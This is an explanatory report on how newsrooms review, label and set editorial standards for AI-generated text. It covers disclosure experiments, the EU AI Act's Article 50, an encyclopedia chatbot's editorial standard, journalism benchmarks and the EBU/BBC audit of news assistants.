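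Even a reviewer who reads every item carefully will miss some faults, such as the pronoun bias that James Fletcher said shows up only across thousands of translations. Kasper Lindskow of JP/Politikens told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms therefore need someone to examine patterns across the output as well as someone to check each item. He expects this need to grow as the tools improve and newsrooms use them for more of their work.

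The two kinds of review need different skills and records. An editor checking one article needs the source material, while someone looking for patterns needs an archive of the AI's output and must know what to count in it and how. During the election, NRK found that checking items one by one was impractical for a large volume of AI output. It had hoped to use AI to look for misleading claims in a large collection of TikTok videos, but its AI manager said nobody could go through 10,000 AI-generated fact checks by hand. The broadcaster settled for a smaller project on which candidates' videos got the most engagement.

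## Whether telling readers about AI serves them

Because reviewers miss some of AI's mistakes, a newsroom might at least tell readers that it used AI and let them decide how much to trust the result. In nearly every policy, the newsroom promises to do this. But few articles carry such a notice, and outlets disagree about how much AI use should require one.

### Four thresholds for a label

As written, the BBC's guidance sets the strictest threshold, requiring disclosure of any use of AI. In practice, the BBC labels AI where audiences might otherwise feel misled. The Guardian and Bloomberg News disclose significant use. The loosest threshold requires disclosure only for output that nobody has reviewed, and it has been the legal minimum in the EU for text on matters of public interest since August 2026.

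The table applies all four to some ordinary cases.

| What the newsroom did | Any use | Significant use | Risk of misleading | Unreviewed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reporter quoted from a machine transcript after checking it against the recording | Label | No label | No label | No label |
| AI translated a news report, and someone who knows both languages checked it | Label | Probably a label | Probably no label | No label |
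| AI drafted a story from a reporter's notes, and an editor checked every line | Label | Label | Editors could disagree | No label |
| AI added a one-sentence summary to a story, and nobody read it before publication | Label | Probably no label | Editors could disagree | Label |

The thresholds for labeling AI use don't form a simple scale. "Any" and "significant" measure how much the AI did, while the third threshold depends on what readers would assume and the fourth, "unreviewed", depends on what the newsroom did with the output. An AI summary published unread needs a label under "any" but might not under "significant". A newsroom that switched from "significant" to "unreviewed" would probably label fewer articles, but it would have to label some that it previously left unlabeled.

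### Why a label might help or harm

Readers can't tell from an article how the newsroom produced it, so supporters of disclosure argue that the newsroom should say when it used AI. Newspapers already name reporters, cite sources and print corrections so that readers can judge the reporting, and AI's part in the writing is the same kind of information. On this view, a newsroom owes readers that information even if they react badly, just as it owes them an embarrassing correction. Trusting News, a US project that helps journalists earn public trust, takes this position in the title of its guide, *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*.

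One objection to labels is that they may lead readers to doubt accurate articles. Another is that readers may assume a person wrote the articles without a label and trust them too much, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) warn in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. That assumption would often be wrong in American newspapers, which Russell and colleagues found rarely disclose AI use.

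Lower trust is sometimes justified. Russell's team also found many more false or unsupported claims in AI-generated articles than in human ones, so it is sensible for readers to be more careful with unreviewed AI text. A label serves readers best if it makes them doubt bad articles more without putting them off good ones.

### What experiments on labels have found

Early experiments were discouraging. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, in which people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them, so the label didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. Altay and Gilardi think people took the label to mean that AI had produced everything without supervision.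 If so, a truthful label can mislead readers about an article that an editor checked.

Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon used real AI-generated journalism in their US survey experiment, *Or they could just not use it?* (2024). Readers found labelled articles less trustworthy but didn't judge them less accurate or less fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted the news and knew more about journalism, who are probably among a newspaper's most valuable readers. The effect largely disappeared when the article listed the sources used to generate it.

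Wang and colleagues better estimate the size of the effect, because they had a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Each participant read either a favourable or a balanced article about universal basic income, formatted to look like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author.

The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating it a point lower. Interest in the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Neither support for the policy nor general concern about online misinformation measurably changed.

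The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news, which suggests that much of the drop came from unfamiliarity. The survey ran in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or weren't sure. AI is much more familiar now, so the label's effect may be smaller. The experiment also covered only one policy issue, and its label described text written entirely by AI, which is a stronger statement than most newsrooms would need to make.

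### Whether more detail helps

Prajod and colleagues tested whether a longer notice reduces the loss of trust. They recruited 40 people around a research campus, and each read 12 short articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The first four had no notice. After that, one group saw one-line notices and the other saw detailed ones. The detailed notices described what the AI had done, stated that a person had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

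| Measure | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Readers willing to subscribe | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |

The one-line notice had little effect on trust. The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Fewer readers wanted to subscribe after seeing the detailed notice than after seeing no notice. This difference just missed statistical significance overall but was significant for articles that AI had largely written.

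The evidence is thin because the analysis covers only 34 people. The articles without a notice always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the differences between articles with and without one. The comparison between the two kinds of notice is fairer, because both groups read in the same order. But the notices differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one listed structuring, language and fact-checking suggestions. Readers may have reacted to what sounded like more AI use, so the experiment can't show that mentioning human review lowers trust.

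The increase in source-checking could be good for readers, whether or not it helps the publisher. The reason participants gave most often for checking a source was interest in the topic, followed by trust.

The researchers left out six of the 40 participants because they had not seen or read the notices in at least one session. This happened in a laboratory, with the notice at the top of the article and an instruction to read it. On a phone, many more readers would probably miss it.

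A list of sources helped in Toff and Simon's experiment, but a detailed notice did not help here. A plausible explanation is that readers can check a list of sources, but have to trust the newsroom a little more to believe that an editor reviewed the article. Neither experiment compared the two directly.

### What readers say they want

Ten newsrooms working with Trusting News wrote their own notices about AI use, put them on real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. Respondents wanted to know how and why the newsroom had used AI, and whether people had overseen it.

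Respondents to the Trusting News survey chose to take part, and they were asked to judge their own reactions, which people often do badly. The results also conflict with Toff and Simon's on who reacts worst. In the survey, younger readers and people who already distrusted the news were more likely to report a negative effect. People who used AI more in their daily lives responded more favorably, which fits the idea that familiarity reduces the penalty.

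In the campus experiment, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed notice, even though it was the version that lowered trust. Eleven preferred a one-line notice, and eight of those suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail. A few doubted that AI editing needed a label. Participants also compared long notices to the cookie messages that people accept without reading.

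*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) draws on the same 34 readers and argues that the gap between what journalists disclose and what readers need is a design problem for researchers in human-computer interaction. The readers proposed, among other things, a visual display of AI's share of the work and explicit "no AI" labels. With a "no AI" label, readers would not have to guess what a missing label means. But the newsroom would still have to set a threshold for AI use, such as whether an article qualifies for the label if the reporter used a machine transcript.

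Readers' preferences also vary with the task. Prajod and colleagues cite research in which audiences preferred that outlets cover routine uses in a general statement of their AI policy rather than label individual articles. That supports disclosing AI transcription on a policy page and labeling only text that AI wrote.

### How the Financial Times decides

*Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) is the most detailed account of how a newsroom decides what to tell readers about its use of AI. It draws on internal documents and interviews with 12 senior managers at the Financial Times, conducted between May and July 2025. Liz Lohn was the newspaper's product director for AI at the time, so the study had unusual access but is partly an insider's account.

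At the FT, panels review proposed uses of AI, decide whether to approve them and advise on disclosure. The internal guidelines call for a more prominent notice when the process is more automatic or has more impact, and when AI generates more of the output, with no single cut-off. They add that "when in doubt, disclosure is the default option". A sliding scale handles small uses better than a yes-or-no rule, but two panels could place the same tool at different points on it.

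Lohn and Simon identify nine factors behind the disclosure decisions, including human oversight, AI's share of the work, the kind of task, how new the system is, the risk of error, what readers expect and what other publishers do. The newspaper doesn't disclose its search team's use of AI, for example, because readers don't see the output directly. AskFT, a chatbot that answers questions using the newspaper's archive, has a strong disclaimer because nobody checks its answers before readers see them.

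Some of the factors in disclosure have little to do with readers' right to know. Notices take up space, especially on phones, and describing the AI methods behind an investigation can take a lot of staff time. Companies that make the tools can also decide part of what a newspaper tells its readers by imposing their own wording. Google required a particular logo before text translated with Google Translate and a paragraph in capital letters after it.

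Managers also worried that too many labels would make readers doubt the journalism. The FT's own research gave some support to this worry, since a few readers who saw AI tools on an article page assumed that AI had written the article. A label therefore has to make clear which part of the page it covers.

The four-point summaries on some FT articles show how quickly the right label can change. The study describes them in one place as edited by journalists and in another as unreviewed before publication. This may be because the FT was then introducing its first feature affecting news content with no human in the loop. The newspaper's guidelines require a more prominent notice on summaries that nobody reads before publication, so whoever removes the review step also has to change the label.

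### What Article 50 requires

In the EU, that change could also decide whether the law requires a label. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure when AI has generated or altered text on matters of public interest. Publishers are exempt if they meet two conditions: the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or company has editorial responsibility for publishing it.

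The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on July 20 that explain these terms. "Public interest" is broad and includes politics, health, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that people may debate. The Commission's examples include a newspaper website's AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who requested it doesn't count as published. AskFT's answers therefore seem to fall outside this duty, although a separate part of Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI.

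Readers must be able to see the notice when they first encounter the text, without searching for it. A general link at the foot of every article, like those VG and Dagbladet adopted in Norway, would probably not be enough for unreviewed AI text in the EU. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

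A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, sets out how to comply. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the first draft would have made publishers classify text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final code drops that requirement but offers optional icons for generated and modified content. In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission and the EU's AI Board confirmed in July that the code was adequate. Publishers that follow it therefore have a recognized way to show that they comply.

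A late change to the law gave AI developers until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. Freshfields notes that publishers got no such delay.

### How the meaning of "human review" decides the label

Most newsroom policies require human review without defining it, but under Article 50 the definition determines whether a reader sees a label. The Commission describes review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance, including at least fact-checking, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

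A spelling and grammar check doesn't count as review that removes the need for a label, nor does a review by another AI system or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. An outlet also can't rely only on having a policy that requires review. Veronika Macurova Krizova described to the Reuters Institute a reviewer who approves a text without opening its citations, and that approval probably wouldn't count either.

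The requirement for relevant knowledge is just as important. An EU newsroom that relied on a reviewer like the TV2 intern who missed the loaded phrase about Norway's wealth tax could have trouble showing that the reviewer knew the subject well enough.

Whether an article needs a label also depends on the order of editing and review. Suppose an editor checks and approves an AI-assisted article, and then an AI tool rewrites it for the newspaper's app. The Commission's guidelines treat the rewritten version as AI text again, because a substantive AI change after approval cancels the exemption. The app version needs a label unless someone reviews it. If the tool had rewritten the article before the editor checked it, neither version would need a label.

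The exemption is a reasonable compromise in that it reserves labels for the text with the weakest safeguards and gives publishers a good reason to check AI output properly. But it also gives them a reason to count a quick glance as a review, especially if they believe that labels drive subscribers away. It does little for readers who want to know whether a person wrote the article, because a thoroughly checked AI draft needs no label. Readers who take a missing label to mean that no AI was used will be wrong about these articles.

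Outsiders will find it hard to detect breaches. An article that an editor checked line by line looks the same as one the editor barely read, and neither has a label. The new machine-readable marks may help show that AI produced a text, but not whether anyone reviewed it.

Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exemption. Freshfields adds that the code doesn't require publishers to record each review. That spares small newsrooms paperwork, but an outlet without records would struggle to prove that an editor had examined a disputed article.

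### What a checkable disclosure rule would state

A newsroom could write a rule that meets the legal minimum and also tells readers when AI did most of the writing. It would need to state five things:

1. **Trigger:** An article needs a label if it contains any sentence that AI wrote, translated or summarized and that no qualified editor has checked against its source. It also needs one if more than half of the published text began as AI output, even after review.
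2. **Act:** The label is one line above the first paragraph that states what the AI did and which part of the page it covers. A link opens a list of the sources and the name of the editor who checked the text, or a statement that nobody did.
3. **Responsibility:** The editor who publishes the article adds the label.
4. **Exemptions:** Spelling corrections need no label. Nor do transcripts that a reporter has checked against the recording, or research that leaves no AI wording in the article.
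5. **Detection:** The publishing system records which passages came from an AI tool, who checked them and when. It restores the label if AI changes the text after approval. Each month, the standards desk compares a sample of unlabelled articles with these records.

The one-half threshold is an editorial choice, and another newsroom could reasonably pick one-third. Either is easier to apply than "significant", because two editors with the same record would reach the same answer. The short line with a link follows what many readers in the campus experiment asked for. In Toff and Simon's experiment, listing the sources reduced the loss of trust. The record would miss text that a reporter pasted in from a personal chatbot account, so reporters would have to declare such text when they file.

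The newsroom should also tell readers what a missing label means. Under this rule, it could truthfully write on its AI page, "We may have used AI on an article without a label, but at most half of the text began as AI output, and an editor checked all of that output against its source."

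## Whether editorial judgement can be written down for a model

Two editors can easily agree on whether an article has a label. They may also agree within seconds that a paragraph is wrong for their paper without being able to name the rule it breaks. A written policy contains only the rules that someone has put into words, so a model could follow all of them and still produce text that every editor at the paper would reject.

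The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge tacit when people use it reliably but can't fully state it. *Editorial Alignment* applies the idea to editors and warns that researchers who ask them to describe their standards in the abstract tend to hear the official policy or a personal rationalization. Much of the knowledge also belongs to the group and changes as colleagues argue over cases. A model given only the policy doesn't learn what a trainee learns from having copy sent back.

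Editors can write down some of what they know, one case at a time. Stylebooks are full of judgements that editors once made by instinct. Politico's entry on "criminal migrants", for example, presumably began when somebody disliked the phrase in a particular story.

### How an encyclopedia wrote its standard

*Editorial Alignment* describes the fullest attempt to write down editorial judgement for a language model, made by a Nordic online encyclopedia that it does not name. The encyclopedia was developing a chatbot that answers readers' questions from its articles. Because the chatbot writes a new answer each time, no editor can check the answer before the reader sees it, and any editorial standard has to work without that check. Before the editors got involved, the project's rules required the chatbot to rely only on the encyclopedia's own content, put the most relevant material first and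 decline questions outside its scope.

Four senior editors, all of whom helped train new colleagues, attended a first workshop in late 2025. They worried that the chatbot would repeat outdated or contradictory articles, and that its formal tone would put off the young people who use the site most. They proposed filtering the sources by quality and age, and changing the tone. They clearly had a tone in mind, but nobody could yet describe it precisely enough to build it into the chatbot.

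The second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore started from editing. Three of the same editors and one new one each chose three of 20 answers the prototype had given real users, and corrected them as they would any other text. At the meeting they explained their changes, and the group turned the reasons into a list of values and rules. The researchers then showed them four answers they had deliberately made unsuitable with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One imitated a plain factual assistant, one a popular-science storyteller, one a friend of middle-school pupils and one a social media personality with emojis. From then on, the editors had to justify every edit by an entry on the list, or change the list if no entry supported an edit they thought necessary.

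That requirement is the cleverest part of the method, because it shows the editors exactly where their practice goes beyond what they have written.

The real answers mostly prompted views on content and structure. One answer described a dialect without explaining the central terms. A user who asked about train departures got the history and geography of the stations before being told that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. A third answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was entirely true but left out information that readers would need to avoid becoming more prejudiced.

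The editors thought the invented answers contained about the right amount of information, but, as one put it, "the tone is off somehow." They rejected anything chatty, condescending or figurative, and anything that guessed at what the reader knew. They had not identified these limits in two earlier discussions of style.

The resulting editorial standard has five values: respect the reader's time, provide appropriate context, present content pedagogically, don't talk down to people, and keep a neutral and measured tone. Twelve rules put them into practice, including these:

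- "Open with a lead paragraph that summarizes the answer and key points"
- "Place historical facts in their geographic and chronological context"
- "Avoid directly addressing the reader"
- "Avoid figurative or narrative language"

Some of the rules are close to specifications. For example, a program could find nearly every answer that addresses the reader as "you". Other rules, such as the one to minimize complexity, still need someone to decide how much complexity is too much.

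The neurodivergence answer is more troubling. The editors agreed that worsening a prejudice would be "very problematic", yet none of the twelve rules clearly forbids it. The closest is the value of providing appropriate context, which the rules specify as definitions, dates and places. An answer could include all of these and leave the prejudice untouched. The editors recognized the fault immediately and discussed it, but did not write a rule against it.

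### What went into the system, and what stayed unresolved

The researchers built the standard into the chatbot mainly through the instructions and material they give the model with each question, and through limits on the form of its answers. The answers no longer sound conversational. They open with an impersonal summary, followed by an optional note on how the system interpreted the question and a longer section for readers who want detail.

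The team began with these changes because the editors gave them high priority and the available techniques suited them. That was sensible, but it meant that ease of implementation helped decide which editorial values reached readers first. The paper also does not report how often the new answers meet the standard, so it shows that editors can write a standard but not that a model can follow it.

The encyclopedia's managers also care about trust, but they care at least as much about reaching younger and less educated readers, and they are more willing to loosen the tone. The editors would rather lose some readers than loosen it. One said that "it's okay for us to require our reader put in some work." The researchers suggest letting managers and designers experiment within the limits of the editors' standard. This doesn't resolve the disagreement if the standard itself drives readers away.

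Management owns the project and can override the standard or let it lapse without asking the editors, who, in the researchers' words, had influence but not power. The paper's remedies resemble what unions want from newsroom policies. Editors would co-own the project, nobody could override the standard without a formal editorial process, and the workshops would recur so that editors could check new answers. Neither workshop included readers, and the researchers leave open whether readers should take part.

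### How much of this applies to news

The researchers say their approach suits any media organization that publishes a model's answers under its own name. It should transfer well, since any newsroom can ask its editors to correct 20 AI summaries and explain their changes. The Financial Times' chatbot, AskFT, poses almost the same problem as the encyclopedia's chatbot, since its answers also reach readers unchecked.

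The rules themselves transfer less well to newsrooms. A ban on narrative language would ruin a feature article. More importantly, the encyclopedia's model retells articles whose writers and editors have already decided what matters. A newsroom model may start from a press release or a transcript, where nobody has made that decision. The facts may also change within the hour, and errors may harm the people in the story.

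The study also involved only five editors at one institution, nearly all chosen because they teach its standards to others, so they could be expected to agree with each other. A newspaper whose politics, sport and culture desks edit differently would probably produce a longer list with more contradictions.

### Trying to measure accuracy, transparency and accountability

People instruct a model with an editorial standard and test it with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a way of scoring the results so that they can compare models. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a day-long workshop at which 23 people with experience of AI in news tried to design benchmarks for journalism. Each group of three or four discussed how to test a model on a value or on a task such as summarizing or fact-checking.

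Accuracy looked the easiest to write down. Participants proposed measuring whether a model's statements were true and how many of the relevant facts it found. But they wanted different levels of accuracy for different jobs, with a stricter standard for text that readers see than for an internal tool. For searches, they thought the task would determine whether it was worse to miss a relevant result or return an irrelevant one. A reporter searching a leak would accept many irrelevant results to avoid missing one document, while a reporter on deadline mostly needs the first result to be right, so a single accuracy score would mislead at least one of them.

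Transparency had two meanings. The first was whether the newsroom tells people about its use of AI, and a participant feared that doing so could damage the business. The second was whether anyone can see how a model reached its answer, a process that a participant thought "inherently not transparent". The accountability group met a similar obstacle, since a model may answer the same question differently the next day. One participant said that "lack of reproducibility hampers accountability".

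A newsroom can measure parts of both values once it applies them to a particular task. For a summarizing tool, it could count the sentences that link to a supporting passage, or run the same document through the tool 20 times and count how often the facts change. These counts would be useful measures of traceability and consistency, but testing the model cannot show whether anyone in the newsroom will answer for a mistake.

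After the workshop, Li and colleagues built a prototype "cookbook" of three editable documents that combine explanations with working code. Each one tests how well models extract information from the data behind a published investigation. One investigation had found about 1,500 reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on six apps. The researchers scored accuracy by comparing a model's classifications with the reporters'. In one dataset the reporters had marked some entries "unsure", so the researchers could test whether models were uncertain about the same ones.

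Only two values, accuracy and uncertainty, became scores. For both, journalists had already recorded their judgements, case by case, in the course of their work. The researchers found few other public datasets like these. Some newsrooms would share internal data for research, but none agreed to publish it for a benchmark. The prototype also can't show how to trade one value off against another, although participants had described several conflicts between values, such as speed and accuracy.

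Participants ended the workshop disagreeing about what to build. Some wanted a standard benchmark to help them choose models and put pressure on developers. Many preferred guidance for running their own tests, to replace the "vibe-based" judgements they now rely on. For most values, the evidence supports providing guidance, since participants couldn't agree on what an expert was, let alone on what made a summary correct. A shared benchmark could still work for quotations and figures. The findings come from researchers' notes, not recordings, and five of the 23 participants were academics, so the findings are better evidence of the difficulties than of how common each opinion is.

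### Editorial values as a scoring guide

Editors can often judge a finished text even when they can't state a rule in advance. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) relied on that skill. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

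The scoring guide turned editorial values into questions about the answer. Journalists judged whether its facts and direct quotations were accurate, whether the sources supported its claims, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context to understand it. For each question, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". The guide gave examples of each rating and defined a significant inaccuracy as one that could materially mislead the reader.

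The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue, and the range among the broadcasters.

| Criterion | All answers | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Direct quotations (answers containing any) | 12% | 2% | 25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
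| Added opinion | 6% | 2% | 15% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26% | 67% |

Some faults would be hard to anticipate in a rule. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a crude joke from a satirical Radio France programme as if it were reporting. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The source had investigated only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Each number was correct, but a reader would conclude that climate change had little to do with most of the events.

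The ranking of the assistants depends heavily on which value matters most. Gemini did worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others. Nearly all of Gemini's issues came from sourcing. On general accuracy, which excluded direct quotations, Gemini had the fewest significant problems, at 14%, and ChatGPT had the most, at 20%. Copilot was worst on context, probably because its answers were the shortest. A newsroom that chose an assistant by its overall score would accept the study's weighting of these values, perhaps without noticing.

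The report includes no figure for how closely two journalists would have agreed about the same answer. The organizers briefed the raters with definitions, examples and videos, and each broadcaster's project team checked every issue that a journalist had rated significant. That check would correct harsh ratings better than lenient ones, because nobody had the same duty to reread answers in which the journalist had found no significant issue.

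The differences between broadcasters are only indirect evidence of whether journalists judged answers consistently. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers per language, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance would put nearly all of their results between about 36% and 54%. The actual range was much wider. The assistants may have done worse in some languages, but according to the report, differences in how journalists applied the scale probably contributed. Raters also chose "don't know" for 4.5% of answers when separating opinion from fact, about three times as often as for accuracy.

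Two editors might apply the same criterion, such as whether a text adds opinion, and reach different judgements. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because some people would consider the same measures inadequate or harmful. Another editor checking for added opinion might accept the word "positive".

The failure rates are old by AI standards, since they describe free products from May and June 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in its first study to 37%. The EBU was still using the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A newer test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard used a different task, with questions based on false stories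 spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Debunking a known falsehood mainly tests accuracy, so this result doesn't show that models have improved as much at handling context. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get their facts right but fail on context and judgement, which lends some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. If that pattern holds, improvements in models are removing more of the faults that newsrooms could already check for than of the faults they couldn't.

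### The values a model arrives with

Newsrooms give instructions to models that developers have already trained to behave in certain ways. *Editorial Alignment* points out that in early work on constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers mostly let hired raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Developers now publish much more detailed accounts of the behaviour they want, but editors still have no part in most decisions about that behaviour.

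Instructions can change a model's behaviour a good deal. The encyclopedia turned a chatty assistant into an impersonal one without retraining it. Customers can't override a developer's hard rules, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, but they probably matter little for everyday news. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

Less visible tendencies are harder to override. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own reporting where possible. Georgia's public broadcaster found that few assistants did so consistently, and that most answers fell back on English-language summaries. An instruction doesn't help if the model or its search tool fails to find the sources. It also can't correct a bias that nobody in the newsroom has noticed. An editor can tell a translation tool not to assume that nurses are women, but only after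 somebody has seen it do so.

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of about 200 works, divides editorial authority into the right to decide what appears, the standing to say what is true, and responsibility for the outcome. A newsroom that publishes a third-party model's text keeps all of the responsibility but shares the decisions with a company that doesn't know the newsroom's readers. Van Drunen, in *Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies*, observes that lawmakers and scholars have paid much less attention to technology companies' power inside newsrooms than to their control over audiences.

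Contracts do little to restore the balance between newsrooms and AI providers. *A nightmare to control* (Piasecki and Helberger, 2025) examined 16 sets of terms, most of which, CNTI reports, let the provider change the conditions without notice. This puts more than confidentiality at risk. A newsroom may spend months adjusting its instructions to one model, and if the provider also replaces that model, the same written editorial standard will produce different text.

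The researchers want media organizations, especially small and local ones, to gain more bargaining power over such terms. Local papers negotiating together could ask for notice before a model changes and time to test the new version against the old. Newsroom policies rarely cover procurement, so few editors can make that demand. An outlet that runs a downloadable model, as the BBC does, can keep a fixed copy but must maintain it themselves.

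### A model that journalists govern

A more ambitious proposal is for journalists to own the model. In the 2025 paper *"Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk"*, Tseng, Young and colleagues worked with journalists to imagine how a journalist-led language model might operate. Li and colleagues summarize the paper's argument that designing a model this way could produce evaluations closer to real newsroom work, build a community and teach journalists about the technology. CNTI calls the idea promising but says it needs much more work.

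Joint ownership would directly address changing terms, because the newsrooms would decide when to update the model and could refuse a change. It would help less with the model's values. The benchmark workshop showed that newsrooms differ over what accuracy and bias mean, so the owners would have to agree on a standard or let each outlet adapt its own version. They would also need shared training data, and the newsrooms that Li and colleagues approached would not publish even the small amounts a benchmark requires. A cooperative that adapted an existing open model would avoid the cost of building one, but it would inherit some of the original developer's choices.

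### Which norms survive translation

The editorial norms that work best when written down for a model are those that someone can check against a source. These include rules on quotations, figures, names and attributions, and the encyclopedia's rule that examples must come from its own articles. The evidence for the right answer is in a recording or a document rather than in the editor's judgement, so two people who disagree can check it. A model will still break these rules sometimes, but the newsroom can find out when it has.

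Editors can partly specify tone by replacing it with features that are easier to describe. A ban on "you" and on figurative language removes most chattiness, but it would also rule out "trade war", which is a metaphor, and allow a condescending paragraph written in the third person. Context can be specified to about the same extent. A rule could require every statistic to come with the number of cases examined, which would have prevented the misleading sentence about extreme weather. But no list of required facts can cover every misleading omission, because whether an omission misleads depends on what readers already believe.

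Editors cannot write down newsworthiness as a fixed rule. An editor choosing the lead story compares it with everything else that happened that day, what readers already know and what the paper could find out by the evening. The same council vote on parking charges might deserve the front page one day and a paragraph the next. Editors can write down general criteria such as impact and novelty, but the weight of each one changes with the day. There is also no direct evidence that a model could apply these criteria, because people had decided what was worth asking before any of these tests began. The encyclopedia's users chose their questions, the broadcasters drew theirs from audience searches, and the benchmark used finished investigations.

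Fairness to an absent party can't be fully written down either, for a different reason. Suppose a councillor tells a meeting that an absent builder cheated the town. A model that summarizes the transcript faithfully will repeat the accusation with no reply, and a stricter rule about keeping to the source will make the story more one-sided. A newsroom can require a reporter to contact anyone a story accuses, and can check that the call took place. It can't specify in advance how much space the builder's answer deserves, or whether the accusation is too weak to print at all. Similarly, every statement in the neurodivergence answer was true, but the answer could still be unfair to the people it described.

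A capable model told only to be fair may still write a good paragraph about the builder. But the instruction is so vague that the judgement comes largely from the model's training, and the newsroom can't be sure the next version of the model will judge the same way. Editors can at least save the paragraphs they find unfair, along with their reasons. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the editors can give the new one the same source material and judge for themselves what it writes.
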